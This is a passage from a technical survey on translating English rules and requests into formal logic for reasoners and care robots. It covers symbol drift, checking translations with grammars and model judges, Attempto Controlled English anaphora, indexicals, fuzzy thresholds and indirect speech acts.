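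### What a formula is correct relative to

Whether a formula is a correct translation depends on what its symbols mean, which the formula itself doesn't specify, as the example of "card" and "flurb" showed. Brunello and colleagues therefore judge a formula relative to the signature, a background theory, and a labelling that gives the intended meaning of each symbol in English. The background theory may be empty or contain axioms such as "no cube is a tetrahedron".

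The choice of signature also determines what later sentences can say. The survey gives three formulas for "Every student passed some exam":

1. ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
2. ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
3. ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

The three formulas differ in what they represent, not in scope, since all three allow different students to have passed different exams. The first represents exams but not grades. The second represents only a property of students, so a reasoner can't connect it with "Ann passed the physics exam" without an extra axiom. The third represents both exams and grades, but it needs a theory that defines which grades are sufficient. None of them is a mistranslation, and which is best depends on what the other sentences are about. A care home that only counts visits could use a property "HadVisit", but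 if it adds a rule about who may visit whom, it needs to represent visitors as well.

A test that compares a model's formula with a single reference answer will therefore mark some good translations as wrong. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving the translator the signature and its labelling, then testing whether its formula is logically equivalent to the reference. They reject a popular softer score that counts how often two formulas agree across combinations of truth values for their parts. This score ignores quantifiers, which many researchers consider the hardest part of translation.

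According to the survey, the best reasoning models already translate well when they are given a labelled signature. Robots suit this arrangement because their sensors and actions supply most of the signature. For a legal text or a care policy, someone has to draw up the signature first. A language model can propose one, but the survey found no work that directly measures the quality of these proposals.

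### Where translations go wrong

Without a fixed signature, a model may use one symbol for "student" and another for "pupil". A reasoner then treats the two as unrelated, as ACE's reasoner does with "card" and "credit-card", and cannot make inferences that depend on the connection between them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, call this symbol drift. To measure it, they took six sets of reasoning problems and made at most two small changes to each problem that preserved its meaning. GPT-4 translated the original and changed versions, and a solver worked out the answers.

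| Change to the wording | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or indirect description for a name | about 27 points |
| A synonym | about 22 points |
| A different part of speech, such as a noun for a verb | about 13 points |
| A different sentence structure, such as passive for active | about 11 points |

GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models probably lose less, but the remedy doesn't depend on the model. Li and colleagues have the translator keep a table in which expressions with the same meaning share one symbol, and this improved accuracy across the models and problems they tried. A signature supplied in advance serves much the same purpose. So does a controlled language with a closed vocabulary, as long as it includes only one of the two words. The parser reports "pupil" if it isn't in the lexicon, but the drift goes unnoticed if both words are there.

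High scores on the standard tests can also be misleading. Arkoudas and Batzoglou classify three of the most common test collections, ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, as controlled English. Programs generated the sentences from formal data, and a typical one is "If someone is young and round then they are kind." A small fixed grammar could also translate these sentences correctly.

FOLIO, whose sentences and formulas experts wrote by hand, is closer to ordinary prose, but several analyses have found errors in its formulas. Its makers used a theorem prover to confirm that the expected conclusions followed, which doesn't catch every mistake. For example, suppose someone formalizes "Every carer is trained" as

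∀x (Carer(x) ↔ Trained(x))

This wrongly makes every trained person a carer. But it still follows that Ann is trained if she is a carer, so testing only Ann's case does not reveal the error.

The target language affects accuracy too. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate the same problems into four formal languages, with eight styles of instruction for each. These are the average shares of problems solved correctly in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA:

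| Target language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pyke, a language of if–then rules | 45.8% |
| Answer set programming | 53.9% |
| First-order logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library | 60.4% |
| First-order logic in its usual notation | 65.3% |

The last two rows use the same logic and the same prover and differ only in notation, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. The ranking also varied from model to model. The small Llama model solved 7% of the problems with answer set programs and 55% with NLTK formulas. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly better with answer set programs than with first-order logic, at 89% to 85%, when it was allowed long outputs. With a tenth of that output limit, it scored 21% in first-order logic.

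First-order logic is thus a reasonable default for an untested model, but anyone building a system would do better to try several languages with the model they intend to use. None of the four languages tested was a controlled English, so the experiment doesn't show whether translating into readable sentences as an intermediate step would raise or lower accuracy.

### Checking a formula against a grammar

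Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check a model's translation without asking another model. Their program works out independently what the English sentence could mean, then tests whether the formula matches one of those meanings. It does so in five steps:

1. It checks that the formula is well formed. Every variable must belong to a quantifier, and each predicate must always have the same number of places.
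2. It parses the English sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists built by hand. A sentence can have several parses, and each of them leaves the scope of "every" and "a" open. Another program then lists the possible scopes.
3. Fixed conversion rules turn each resulting reading into a formula, or mark it as unsupported.
4. The program matches up the names of predicates, so that "Saw" in one formula corresponds to "see" in another. It doesn't match synonyms.
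5. A solver called Z3 looks for a situation in which the translator's formula and the reading differ in truth value. If no such situation exists, the two are equivalent.

FOL-Proof accepts the formula if it is equivalent to at least one reading. It rejects the formula if it has searched every reading it can handle and found no match. Otherwise it abstains, for example when the solver runs out of time.

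Take "Every student saw a teacher", which has the same two readings as "Everybody loves somebody". Suppose a model writes

∀x (Student(x) ∧ ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y)))

The "∧" after "Student(x)" should be an arrow. As written, the formula means that everything is a student and saw a teacher. Z3 can produce a situation in which the only student saw a teacher who isn't a student. Both readings of the English are true there but the formula is false, so FOL-Proof rejects the formula.

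This is the "generate and test" method that Schwertel decided against for ACE because sentences have so many readings. The number is still a problem, since long sentences can have thousands of parses, and Clark and Katz normally stop at 20 parses and 120 readings per sentence. But the user no longer has to look through the readings, because the program needs only one that matches.

Clark and Katz first tested FOL-Proof on correct translations from four collections. It accepted every translation in RuleTaker, PrOntoQA and LongFaithCheck, a set of long sentences they built to be difficult. In ProofWriter it accepted 78% and abstained on the rest. They then introduced a single error into correct formulas, such as a lost negation, a swapped quantifier or a reversed "if". FOL-Proof rejected all of the nearly 50,000 faulty formulas. On translations that language models had written, its verdicts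 matched the reference answers at least 99.7% of the time in each collection.

These results are excellent, but they come from very regular English. Clark and Katz used a language model to help prepare a separate set of conversion rules for each application domain, and tested the rules on cases from the collections themselves. The model-written translations from ProofWriter also covered only sentences that the rules support. A care home's policies would need a new set of rules and would probably cause more abstentions. The program couldn't check some policies at all, because it doesn't support words like "must" and "may", most statements about time, or pronouns that refer back to an earlier sentence. For example, it couldn't certify any translation of "The robot must open the curtains within a minute."

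### Model judges and back-translation

Two other checks rely on language models and work on any kind of sentence. In the first, a model compares the sentence with the formula and judges whether they match. In the second, back-translation, a model turns the formula back into English, and a program or another model compares the result with the original. A stricter version translates the new English into a second formula and tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

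Clark and Katz ran adapted versions of these checks on the same correct and faulty formulas:

| Check | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: faulty rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: faulty rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One model judge | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three judges | 99.4% | 61.1% | 99.9% | 26.8% |
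| Back-translation, comparing formulas | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| Back-translation, comparing clauses | 53.0% | 86.3% | 59.1% | 68.4% |

On long sentences, the single judge approved half of the faulty formulas. Adding two more judges let more of them through, probably because the new judges were more lenient and outvoted the first. Comparing formulas after back-translation missed most errors on ProofWriter and rejected almost everything on LongFaithCheck. Each extra translation can introduce another mistake, and these models had trouble with long sentences. Of the 3,000 formulas they wrote for LongFaithCheck, 1,288 weren't well formed.

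All the judges and translators were small open models, which Clark and Katz chose partly because they are cheap to run. Current frontier models would very likely do better. They wouldn't necessarily escape the main weakness of back-translation, which is that a model can make the same mistake in both directions. Suppose a model reads "The robot opens the curtains only if the user is dressed" as

Dressed → Opens

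The arrow should point the other way. If the model also uses "only if" when translating this formula back into English, the new sentence is identical to the original and the check passes. A fixed paraphraser such as ACE's can't hide the error like this, because it words every formula of that shape the same way, whatever the original sentence was. It would give "If the user is dressed then the robot opens the curtains", and an attentive author would see the difference.

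### Possible readings and intended ones

FOL-Proof accepts a formula that matches any reading the grammar allows. For "A carer visits every resident", it should accept both the formula with one carer for everybody and the formula with possibly different carers, although only one of them is what the manager wants. Clark and Katz found this effect when they looked at the few cases in which their program disagreed with the reference answers. In five LongFaithCheck cases, a sentence of the form "Some A does something to every B" had received the less obvious scope. In another five, "Some A is not P" had become

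¬∃x (A(x) ∧ P(x))

which means that no A is P. On this pattern, "Some carer is not trained" could pass as "No carer is trained". The grammar permits that reading, but hardly any English speaker would intend it.

Clark and Katz suggest that if such cases count as genuine ambiguity, the program's accuracy on the two collections concerned rises to 100%. That is fair for the scope examples but too generous for "Some A is not P". For someone relying on a rule, whether a reading is the intended one or only a possible one matters more than the score. Clark and Katz also cite an audit of two collections, FOLIO and MALLS, in which up to 48% of the sentences had several legitimate readings. For those sentences, acceptance shows that the translation is a legitimate reading, but not that it is the intended one.

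Accepting only certified formulas can leave many questions unanswered. When Clark and Katz let a reasoner answer a question only if FOL-Proof had accepted every sentence in the problem, all its answers were correct. But it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 56.7% in PrOntoQA and 70.2% in RuleTaker, because one uncertified sentence is enough to block a whole problem. If each of twenty rules has a 95% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, all twenty will pass only 36% of the time. This is a minor problem for a care robot's permanent rules, since a person can look at the few that fail, but a serious one for a spoken command that the robot should carry out immediately.

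Another option is to send rejected formulas back to the translator. Clark and Katz did this with 500 rejected translations from LongFaithCheck, allowing up to three new attempts at each:

| What the translator received | Share eventually accepted |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to try again | 4.8% |
| A short diagnosis of the error | 22.8% |
| The formulas of the closest readings, with a diagnosis | 62.6% |

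A model that makes a mistake once evidently tends to repeat it or make another. In the last row, the translator was given acceptable answers and still failed more than a third of the time, although a stronger model would probably copy them more reliably. Those answers were the readings closest to the faulty formula. The closest reading may not be what the author meant, so a repair can pass the check and still be wrong, as with the suggested repairs for conflicting rules.

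### Asking the author before applying a rule

The author usually knows which reading is right, and the tool ABDA-NL prompts the author for it. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, a public web service, as a way to explore arguments about a case, such as the dispute between Popov and Hayashi over who owned a baseball. Each case has rules with exceptions, much like the curtain rule. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another blocks that inference if his testimony is inconsistent and inconsistent testimony is unreliable. A fixed program, not a language model, works out which conclusions stand.

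The language model turns a user's plain English into a structured proposal for a new rule. The proposal must include the conditions, the conclusion, whether the rule can have exceptions, and descriptions of any new symbols. Fixed checks then reject proposals with missing names or references to rules that don't exist, and the model has up to three attempts. A second model call checks for mismatches between the request and the proposal, but its comments are only advice. Finally, the user sees the rule as a sentence and in its exact formal notation, and can apply, refine or cancel it.

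The English sentence comes from templates and a glossary, so if the formal rule reverses a condition or drops a "not", the English does too. The glossary is the weak point, because when a proposal contains a new symbol, the model also writes its description. Suppose the case already has a symbol for "Popov's testimony is inconsistent", and the model introduces another, described as "Popov contradicted himself". The new rule reads well, but nothing in the case makes its condition true, so the rule never has any effect. This is another example of symbol drift. The instructions tell the model to reuse existing symbols, but Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that it may reuse a symbol in one run and invent a new one in another.

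Users can also notice an error when they apply a rule, because the program recalculates the whole case and highlights every conclusion that has changed. If a rule was supposed to defeat Popov's claim and nothing is highlighted, something is wrong. The highlighting helps even people who would never spot a duplicate symbol, because it shows them consequences instead of notation. It works only for facts already in the case, though, so users have to invent a case to test a rule for a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

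Bowers and colleagues don't report how often users catch a bad proposal, but they do test the models. The service offers a model only if it passes every case in a set of trials, every time. ABDA-NL also lets AI agents request proposals and apply them. The service never applies a proposal by itself, but when an agent uses it, the agent is the reviewer. One language model is then judging another's translation, and the person who wanted the rule may never see the translation.

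## Requests whose meaning depends on the situation

The checks in the previous section compare a formula with a sentence. That isn't enough for "Bring me that cup tomorrow if it's warm", because the words alone don't determine who wants the cup, which cup it is, which day to bring it or how warm it has to be. A human carer would get all this from the situation. ACE applies a fixed rule instead. It interprets each sentence in the light of the ones before it and, in the words of Fuchs and Kaljurand, "No further context exists."

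### How ACE decides what "it" and "the ball" refer to

Fuchs and Kaljurand use the example of a cash machine called SimpleMat. Their first sentence is about a customer who enters a card and a code. If followed by "If a code is valid then SimpleMat accepts a card," the second sentence would apply to any valid code, and the machine could satisfy it by accepting any card. With "the code" and "the card" instead, it would apply only to the code and card that the customer has just entered. "The code" and "the card" are anaphors, and the earlier phrases they refer to are their antecedents.

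Fuchs (2005), in *Resolution of anaphors in discourse representation structures*, documents the part of the parser that looks for antecedents. For a phrase with "the", the search comes down to four steps:

1. List the earlier noun phrases that are accessible, a condition explained below.
2. Discard those that differ from the anaphor in gender or number.
3. Discard those that don't fit the description. "The blue ball" needs an antecedent that is a ball and is blue.
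4. Take the most recent of the rest.

Attempto's own example is "There is a blue ball. There is a red ball. John sees the ball." Both balls fit the description, but "the ball" refers to the red one because it was mentioned last, even if the writer was looking at the blue one. To refer to the blue one, the writer has to say "the blue ball".

The order of the sentences therefore matters. This could surprise the user of a robot whose camera software writes the sentences. If the software describes the objects on a table from left to right, "the cup" always means the cup furthest to the right. The parser gives no warning, because it warns only when the search fails.

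A pronoun has no description to match, but its antecedent can't be the subject of the pronoun's own verb. In "John has a card. Bob sees him and takes it", "him" is John and "it" is the card. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* discusses the example "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him." Liz pokes Stanley if she is joining in, but Phil if she is reacting to what he did. ACE always takes "him" to be Stanley, the man mentioned last, regardless of how the events are connected.

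Whether an antecedent is accessible depends on which box it is in. A thing introduced in an inner box, such as the box for a negated statement, isn't available outside it:

| Text | Can "it" be the card? |
|---|---|
| John enters a card. It is correct. | Yes |
| John does not enter a card. It is correct. | No |
| John can enter a card. It is correct. | No |
| Every customer has a card. It is correct. | No |
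| If a customer has a card then he enters it. | Yes |

In the second row there may be no card for "it" to refer to. The same is true of the third row, because John may never use his ability. In the last row, the "then" part can refer to things in the "if" part, but a later sentence cannot. Proper names are accessible from everywhere.

### "Fetch a cup" and "fill it"

In Attempto's grammar, a command consists of an addressee, a comma, one verb phrase and an exclamation mark. A user can tell a robot called Robbie "Robbie, fetch a cup!", but "Robbie, fetch a cup and fill it!" has one verb phrase too many. The obvious solution is to use two commands:

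```
Robbie, fetch a cup!
Robbie, fill it!
```

This fails too, because a command has its own box. The cup isn't accessible afterwards, so the parser can't find an antecedent for "it" and reports an error. The rule makes some sense, since Robbie may never fetch a cup. But an English speaker easily understands "it" to mean whichever cup Robbie brings.

Changing the second command to "Robbie, fill the cup!" removes the error but creates a worse problem. When a phrase with "the" has no antecedent, the parser treats it as if it began with "a" and only gives a warning. Robbie could then obey both commands by bringing one cup and filling another.

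Attempto's rules suggest two ways to rewrite such texts. One is to put everything into a single command, and the other is to introduce the object in a statement first. For the cup, they give:

- Robbie, fill a cup that Robbie fetches!
- There is a cup. Robbie, fetch the cup! Robbie, fill the cup!

The single command doesn't specify that the fetching comes first. The version with a statement changes the meaning of the request, as simplified formulas show:

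Original: Command(∃x (Cup(x) ∧ Fetches(Robbie, x)))

Rewritten: ∃x (Cup(x) ∧ Command(Fetches(Robbie, x)) ∧ Command(Fills(Robbie, x)))

Any cup will satisfy the original request. The rewritten version requires Robbie to fetch a particular cup, but the formula doesn't identify which one. The robot's developers can let Robbie choose, but that is their own convention and not part of ACE.

Pronouns remain risky even after the rewriting. Given "There is a cup. There is a kettle. Robbie, fetch the cup! Robbie, fill it!", Robbie has to fill the kettle, because "it" refers to the most recent accessible object and the mention of the cup inside a command doesn't count.

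An unknown name can cause the parser to misinterpret a pronoun. The parser treats an unknown capitalised word as a name with no gender, then gives it the gender of the first pronoun that refers to it. If the lexicon doesn't contain the name Aoife, the rules interpret "it" in "Robbie, fetch a cup for Aoife! Robbie, wash it!" as Aoife rather than the cup.

### "The robot" when nobody has mentioned a robot

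Attempto's example of a phrase with no antecedent is "John goes to the bank", where "the bank" introduces a new object. That does little harm in a simple statement. Inside a rule, it can change which things the rule covers. If a set of rules begins with "If the alarm rings then the robot stops", the formula is

∀x (Alarm(x) ∧ Rings(x) → ∃y (Robot(y) ∧ Stops(y)))

The rule now applies to every alarm, including one in the building next door, and any robot can satisfy it by stopping. In a care home with two robots, the one in danger could keep going while the other stopped. If the next rule also mentions "the robot", it may be about a different one, because a rule can't refer back to a robot introduced inside the previous rule.

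An author can prevent this by starting the text with "There is a robot. There is an alarm." Later phrases then refer back to those two objects, unless someone introduces a second robot further down. A proper name is safer, because every occurrence of "Robbie" refers to the same thing.

### "I", "here" and "tomorrow"

Some words refer to different things on different occasions, even without any earlier mention. Kaplan (1978), in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning for them. A word's character is the rule for using it, which every competent speaker knows; for "I", the rule is roughly that it refers to the speaker. A word's content is what it contributes on a particular occasion. When Kaplan said "I was insulted yesterday" on 21 April 1973, the content was that David Kaplan is insulted on 20 April 1973. Another speaker, or Kaplan a day later, would express a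 different content with the same words.

In Kaplan's formal logic, a context supplies a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world. A sentence's character is a function from contexts to contents, and its content is a function from times and worlds to "true" or "false".

When a robot stores a request, it matters whether it stores the words or their content. Suppose a resident, Ann, says on Monday, "Wake me tomorrow at seven." The robot should store the content, which is to wake Ann at seven on Tuesday. If it stores the words and interprets them again each morning, "tomorrow" is always a day away and the robot never wakes her. But if Ann says, "Read me today's menu every morning," the robot should keep "me" fixed as Ann and work out "today" again each morning.

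An automated reasoner also has to treat "I", "here" and "now" with some care. Kaplan points out that nobody can say "I am here now" falsely, so the sentence is true in every context and counts as valid in his logic. But it isn't necessarily true, because the speaker could have been somewhere else, so the usual step from "valid" to "necessarily true" fails. Standard deontic logic has a similar rule, that every theorem is obligatory. If these words were added to that logic and the rule were kept, "I am here now" would be obligatory, and a resident stuck in a lift would have a duty to be there.

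Theorem provers can handle such words if contexts are part of the logic. In the machine-checked version of Gewirth's argument that Benzmüller and colleagues describe, the proof takes an arbitrary context and an arbitrary individual, "I", and derives that individual's right to freedom and well-being. Because both are arbitrary, the conclusion holds for every agent from every perspective. An argument like this requires no information about the speaker, but a robot can't carry out Ann's request without knowing who "me" is.

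ACE leaves most of these words out. Its grammar has no "me", "my" or "that cup", and it allows "you" only in commands. Users can add "tomorrow" to the lexicon as an adverb, but the formula then attaches it to the verb as a symbol with no connection to a date. ACE uses single capital letters as variables, including "I", so under the published grammar "I must rest" is a correct sentence that means something must rest.

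A system that accepted these words would need extra inputs:

| Word | What the system needs to know | Rule of use |
|---|---|---|
| I, me | Who is speaking | The speaker |
| you | Whom the speaker is addressing | The person or robot addressed |
| tomorrow | The date of the request | The day after that date |
| here, now | The place and time, and how large an area or period the speaker means | The area or period around them |
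| that cup, him | What is in view, where the speaker is pointing and what the speaker has in mind | Disputed |

Schlenker (2010), in *Indexicals*, draws the main distinction between words like "I", "here" and "now", which depend only on who is talking to whom, where and when, and demonstratives like "that", which also depend on what the speaker intends to refer to. A microphone that recognises voices, a clock and a floor plan can supply most of the information needed for the first kind, but no sensor detects the speaker's intentions.

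Even easier words like "here" and "now" have exceptions. "Clean here" could mean the table or the whole room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* mentions a person who points at a map and says "Next week, I'll be here", and the recorded message "I am not here now". By Kaplan's rule the message can never be true, yet callers understand it because they take "now" to be the time of the call. A robot that passes on recorded messages would need a different rule for them.

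Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding what "that cup" refers to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin McGinn suggested that it refers to the first cup on a line drawn from the speaker's pointing finger. This rule would be easy to program, but Jeffrey King objects that people often point vaguely towards many objects at once. Kaplan first emphasised the pointing, but later decided that the intention behind it determines the reference. However, a speaker's intentions can conflict. A nurse who says "Give him his tablets" may mean both Joe and the man in front of her because she mistakenly believes they are the same person. King proposes that the speaker must intend the object and an attentive hearer must recognise that intention. Others suspect that no single rule covers every case.

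Designers can have a robot use McGinn's line to choose a cup, hold it up and ask "This one?" without waiting for philosophers to agree. That works for cups, but for the nurse's tablets the robot should ask for a name, because she would repeat her mistake by answering "yes" to "This man?"

### "Warm" and "distressed"

The meaning of a word of degree, such as "warm", depends on what it describes. A room at 22°C is warm, but a bath at 22°C is cold. ACE uses the same symbol for "warm" in both cases and leaves its meaning to whoever supplies the axioms. It doesn't build in the connection between "warm" and "warmer" either. From "The kitchen is warm" and "The lounge is warmer than the kitchen", a reasoner can't conclude that the lounge is warm unless somebody adds an axiom.

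The simplest solution is a fixed threshold, like the 19°C in the dressing robot's time limits. At 18.9°C the robot has 90 seconds to finish, and at 19°C it has two minutes. The jump is arbitrary, but anyone who knows the temperature can predict which limit applies.

Assadi and Inverardi argue that classifying statements as simply true or false is too crude for ethical rules. In January 2026 they proposed using fuzzy logic instead, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. They applied it to the two conditions in the curtain rule, "dressed" and "highly distressed".

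For "dressed", the user gives each type of clothing a score and chooses a threshold, here 0.8:

| Clothing | Score |
|---|---|
| Dress | 1 |
| Nightgown or robe | 0.8 |
| Trousers or skirt | 0.5 |
| Shirt or other top | 0.4 |
| Socks, hat or belt | 0.1 |
| Jewellery or sunglasses | 0 |

A shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. Only the highest score in each category counts, so a second pair of socks makes no difference. A man in a dressing gown, whose case no formula could settle earlier, now scores just high enough to count as dressed. The result reflects the user's own view of privacy rather than a programmer's.

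The details still need checking because the paper's algorithm and formula disagree. The algorithm adds only distinct scores, so if a user gives shirts and trousers 0.5 each, it counts 0.5 once and classifies the user as undressed when wearing both. The formula adds both scores and gives 1.

Distress takes more work. The system reads the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and gives each reading a degree of membership in categories such as "medium" and "high". For a 40-year-old, a heart rate of 90 to 153 is medium and one above 180 is high. Between 153 and 180 it is partly both. If these limits are the corners of the paper's membership functions, a heart rate of 170 has these degrees:

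Medium: (180 − 170) / (180 − 153) = 0.37

High: (170 − 153) / (180 − 153) = 0.63

A table of rules then assigns low, medium or high distress to every combination of categories, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each rule's weight is the smallest of its four degrees of membership, and the final score is the weighted average. To keep the example short, suppose that age, blood pressure and temperature each belong fully to one category, and that the table pairs a medium heart rate with medium distress and a high one with high distress. The score is

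(0.37 × 0.5 + 0.63 × 0.8) / (0.37 + 0.63) = 0.69

Assadi and Inverardi set the cut-off at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains if the score is high enough, even if the user is undressed. At a heart rate of 160, the score is 0.58 and the curtains stay closed. The score changes gradually, but the curtains have to be either open or closed. In this example the decision switches at a heart rate of exactly 162, so a fixed threshold of 162 would have had the same effect.

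The switching point is harder to predict when all four readings are used. The paper's age functions make a 40-year-old 0.1 "young" and 0.29 "middle-aged". Because the smallest degree sets each rule's weight, these low numbers limit the influence of the heart rate. If the table treats both age groups alike, the switch moves from 162 to just under 156, for a reason unrelated to distress.

The user sets the clothing scores and their threshold. The heart-rate limits come from a Harvard health guide, and the age functions come from Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy logic. The designers must choose the typical values, the cut-off and an outcome for each of the 81 combinations of categories. Distress overrides the privacy exception, so the designers' numbers determine when the user's preferences about clothing no longer apply.

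Small differences in these choices can reverse the result. In the paper's example, the distress score is 0.635 and the robot opens the curtains. If the designer had put the cut-off at 0.65, halfway between the typical values for medium and high distress, the robot would have kept them closed. The heart-rate limits are also doubtful. The range from 90 to 153 is usually recommended to 40-year-olds for exercise, and 180 is the usual estimate of their maximum. Someone sitting in a bedroom in a panic, with a heart rate of 130, would count as medium.

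The SLEEC condition "userDistressed > medium" also needs a scale, and readers can't tell from the rule who made the scale or how. With fuzzy logic, people can at least inspect and change the numbers. Fuzzy logic is most useful for conditions like "dressed", where the user can understand each number and has good reason to choose it. For distress, a carer could more easily check a few plain thresholds, or the robot could ask the user.

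### Supplying the situation as data

A system can handle "me" and "tomorrow" without changing the controlled language if a separate program replaces these words before parsing. For example, "Wake me tomorrow at seven" becomes a request to wake Ann at seven on Tuesday 5 May. The robot reads this version back to Ann, who can correct it if the robot has mistaken her for someone else. The robot stores this version in place of her words.

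Letting a request's meaning depend on the situation gives up part of what made ACE predictable. Clark, Murray and colleagues (2010), in *Naturalness vs. Predictability*, call the choice between those two qualities a key debate in controlled languages. To check such a request, an auditor needs both the text and a record of who spoke, where and when. With that record, anyone can repeat the translation and get the same result, and the speaker can usually foresee it.

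For "the cup", the record has to include the camera software's list of objects. An auditor can then repeat the translation, but the user can't foresee it, because the user sees the table, not the software's list. A better rule than "most recent" would be to accept "the cup" when exactly one cup is in view and ask the user otherwise. Fuzzy scores are even harder to foresee. The calculation always gives the same answer for the same readings, but hardly anyone could predict that answer from the rule's wording.

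Data can only narrow down what "that cup" or "him" refers to, because the answer depends on what the speaker has in mind. Collecting the data also reduces privacy. To work out where someone is pointing, the robot needs a camera running in the bedroom, and the curtain rule exists because people don't always want to be seen there.

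## What requests and rules leave unsaid

A request can be clear in every word and still ask for something the person doesn't want. Kornai and colleagues, who proposed basing AI safety on a provable moral principle, give an example about files. They asked ChatGPT for a script to delete every file in one folder that also appears in a second folder. People usually do this to get rid of duplicates. With A and B for the two folders, the request is

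∀f (In(f, A) ∧ In(f, B) → DeleteFrom(f, A))

Now suppose both names stand for the same folder, perhaps because the user made a mistake when typing one of them. Every file in A is then also in B, so the request becomes

∀f (In(f, A) → DeleteFrom(f, A))

A script that follows this correctly empties the folder, and no other copy exists.

Kornai and colleagues call ChatGPT's script correct apart from such cases, but the version they print compares whole paths instead of file names. It looks for "photos/cat.jpg" in a list that contains "backup/cat.jpg", finds no match and normally deletes nothing. If the user enters the same folder twice, every path matches and the script deletes everything.

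A script that did compare names could fail in two further ways. The second folder may contain only a symbolic link, a pointer to the file in the first folder, so deleting that file leaves a pointer to nothing. Or the folders may contain different files with the same name, such as photos numbered 0001 by two different cameras.

The user could add an exception for each case, but one statement of the purpose covers all three: the contents of every file must still exist somewhere after the deletion. In the terms used by tools that check SLEEC rules, losing the last copy would be a "concern", and the original request would be "insufficient" because a program can obey it and still cause the loss. Most users would never think to say that the contents must survive, since for them that is the whole point of deleting duplicates.

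### Requests in the form of statements

Sometimes people leave the request itself unsaid. Suppose Ann, a care-home resident, says "It is cold in here" to a robot next to an open window. A parser for a controlled language would record a fact about the temperature, and the robot would leave the window open.

The philosopher John Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979) deals with sentences like this. Someone who says "I want you to do it" means the statement, but mainly uses it to make a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains the difference between statements and requests with two identical lists. A man takes a shopping list to a grocery store, and a detective following him writes down what he buys. The man's purchases are supposed to match his list, while the detective's list is supposed to match the purchases. Ann's sentence is worded as a statement, like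 the detective's list, but she wants the robot to treat it as a request, like the shopping list.

Grammar alone doesn't show which sentences work this way. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, point out that "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request, while "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally isn't. The two questions have the same literal meaning, so a faithful formalization would give them the same formula and lose the difference in wording that signals the request.

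The literal question can matter too. According to *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979), a speaker may mean it seriously or only as a formality, and listeners have to judge which. When a researcher asked 61 students on a university campus whether they could say what time it was, 31 answered both the question and the request, as in "Yes, I can. It's six." If Ann asks the robot "Can you lift me?", she may want it to lift her or only to know whether it is strong enough. A robot that isn't strong enough should answer the literal question before it tries to lift her.

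### The inference from words to wishes

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) explains how listeners work out what a speaker implies. They assume that the speaker is cooperating by saying what is required at that point in the conversation. Grice divides this principle into maxims: give enough information and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Similar expectations apply to actions. Someone who asks for four screws expects four and not six, even though anyone who hands over six has also handed over four.

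In one of Grice's examples, a stranded driver says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed or had no petrol. The passer-by therefore implies, without saying so, that the garage may be open and have petrol to sell. Grice calls this kind of implication a conversational implicature.

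Grice also sets out the general steps of such an inference. For Ann's remark they would be:

1. Ann has said that it is cold.
2. There is no reason to think that she isn't cooperating, so the remark has a point.
3. It would have no point unless she wanted the robot to do something about the cold.
4. She knows that the robot can work this out.
5. She has done nothing to prevent it from drawing this conclusion.
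6. She therefore means that she wants the robot to do something about the cold.

Step 3 is the hardest to justify, because Ann may only be making conversation. The conclusion is also vague, since she might want the robot to close the window, turn up the heating or bring a blanket. Grice accepts this vagueness. If several explanations would make sense of a remark, the implicature is that one or another of them is true, and the list may be open-ended. That is enough for a listener who only has to understand Ann, but the robot has to choose an action.

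Ann could also cancel the request by adding "but leave the window open, I like the air". This means her first sentence only suggested the request, so a reasoner needs a nonmonotonic logic to draw such conclusions safely.

### Premises about what the speaker wants

Perrault and Allen's account was the basis of a program that played an information clerk at a railway station. The program treats speaking as one kind of action among others, with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. For "Do you have the salt?", the reasoning goes roughly like this:

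1. The speaker wants to know whether the listener has the salt.
2. Someone who wants to know whether something is true may want it to be true, so perhaps the speaker wants the listener to have the salt.
3. The listener has to have the salt in order to pass it, so perhaps the speaker wants the listener to pass it.
4. The speaker intends the listener to recognise all this, so the question is a request.

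If both people can see that the listener has the salt, an answer to the literal question would tell the speaker nothing new, so the speaker is more likely to be making a request. The fourth step separates a request from ordinary helpfulness. When a customer asks where the steaks are and the clerk says "How many do you want?", the clerk has guessed the customer's goal and decided to help, whether or not the customer meant to ask for help.

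To interpret Ann's remark in the same way, a reasoner would need premises that her sentence doesn't supply:

| Premise | Where the robot might get it |
|---|---|
| Ann knows that the robot can already tell it is cold | Their earlier conversations |
| Ann wants to be warmer | General knowledge about people |
| Closing the window would make the room warmer | A model of the room and the weather |
| The robot can close the window, and Ann knows this | Its list of actions, and her past requests |
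| Ann expects the robot to work out what she wants | The conventions of conversation |
| Ann has no reason to keep the window open | A default assumption |

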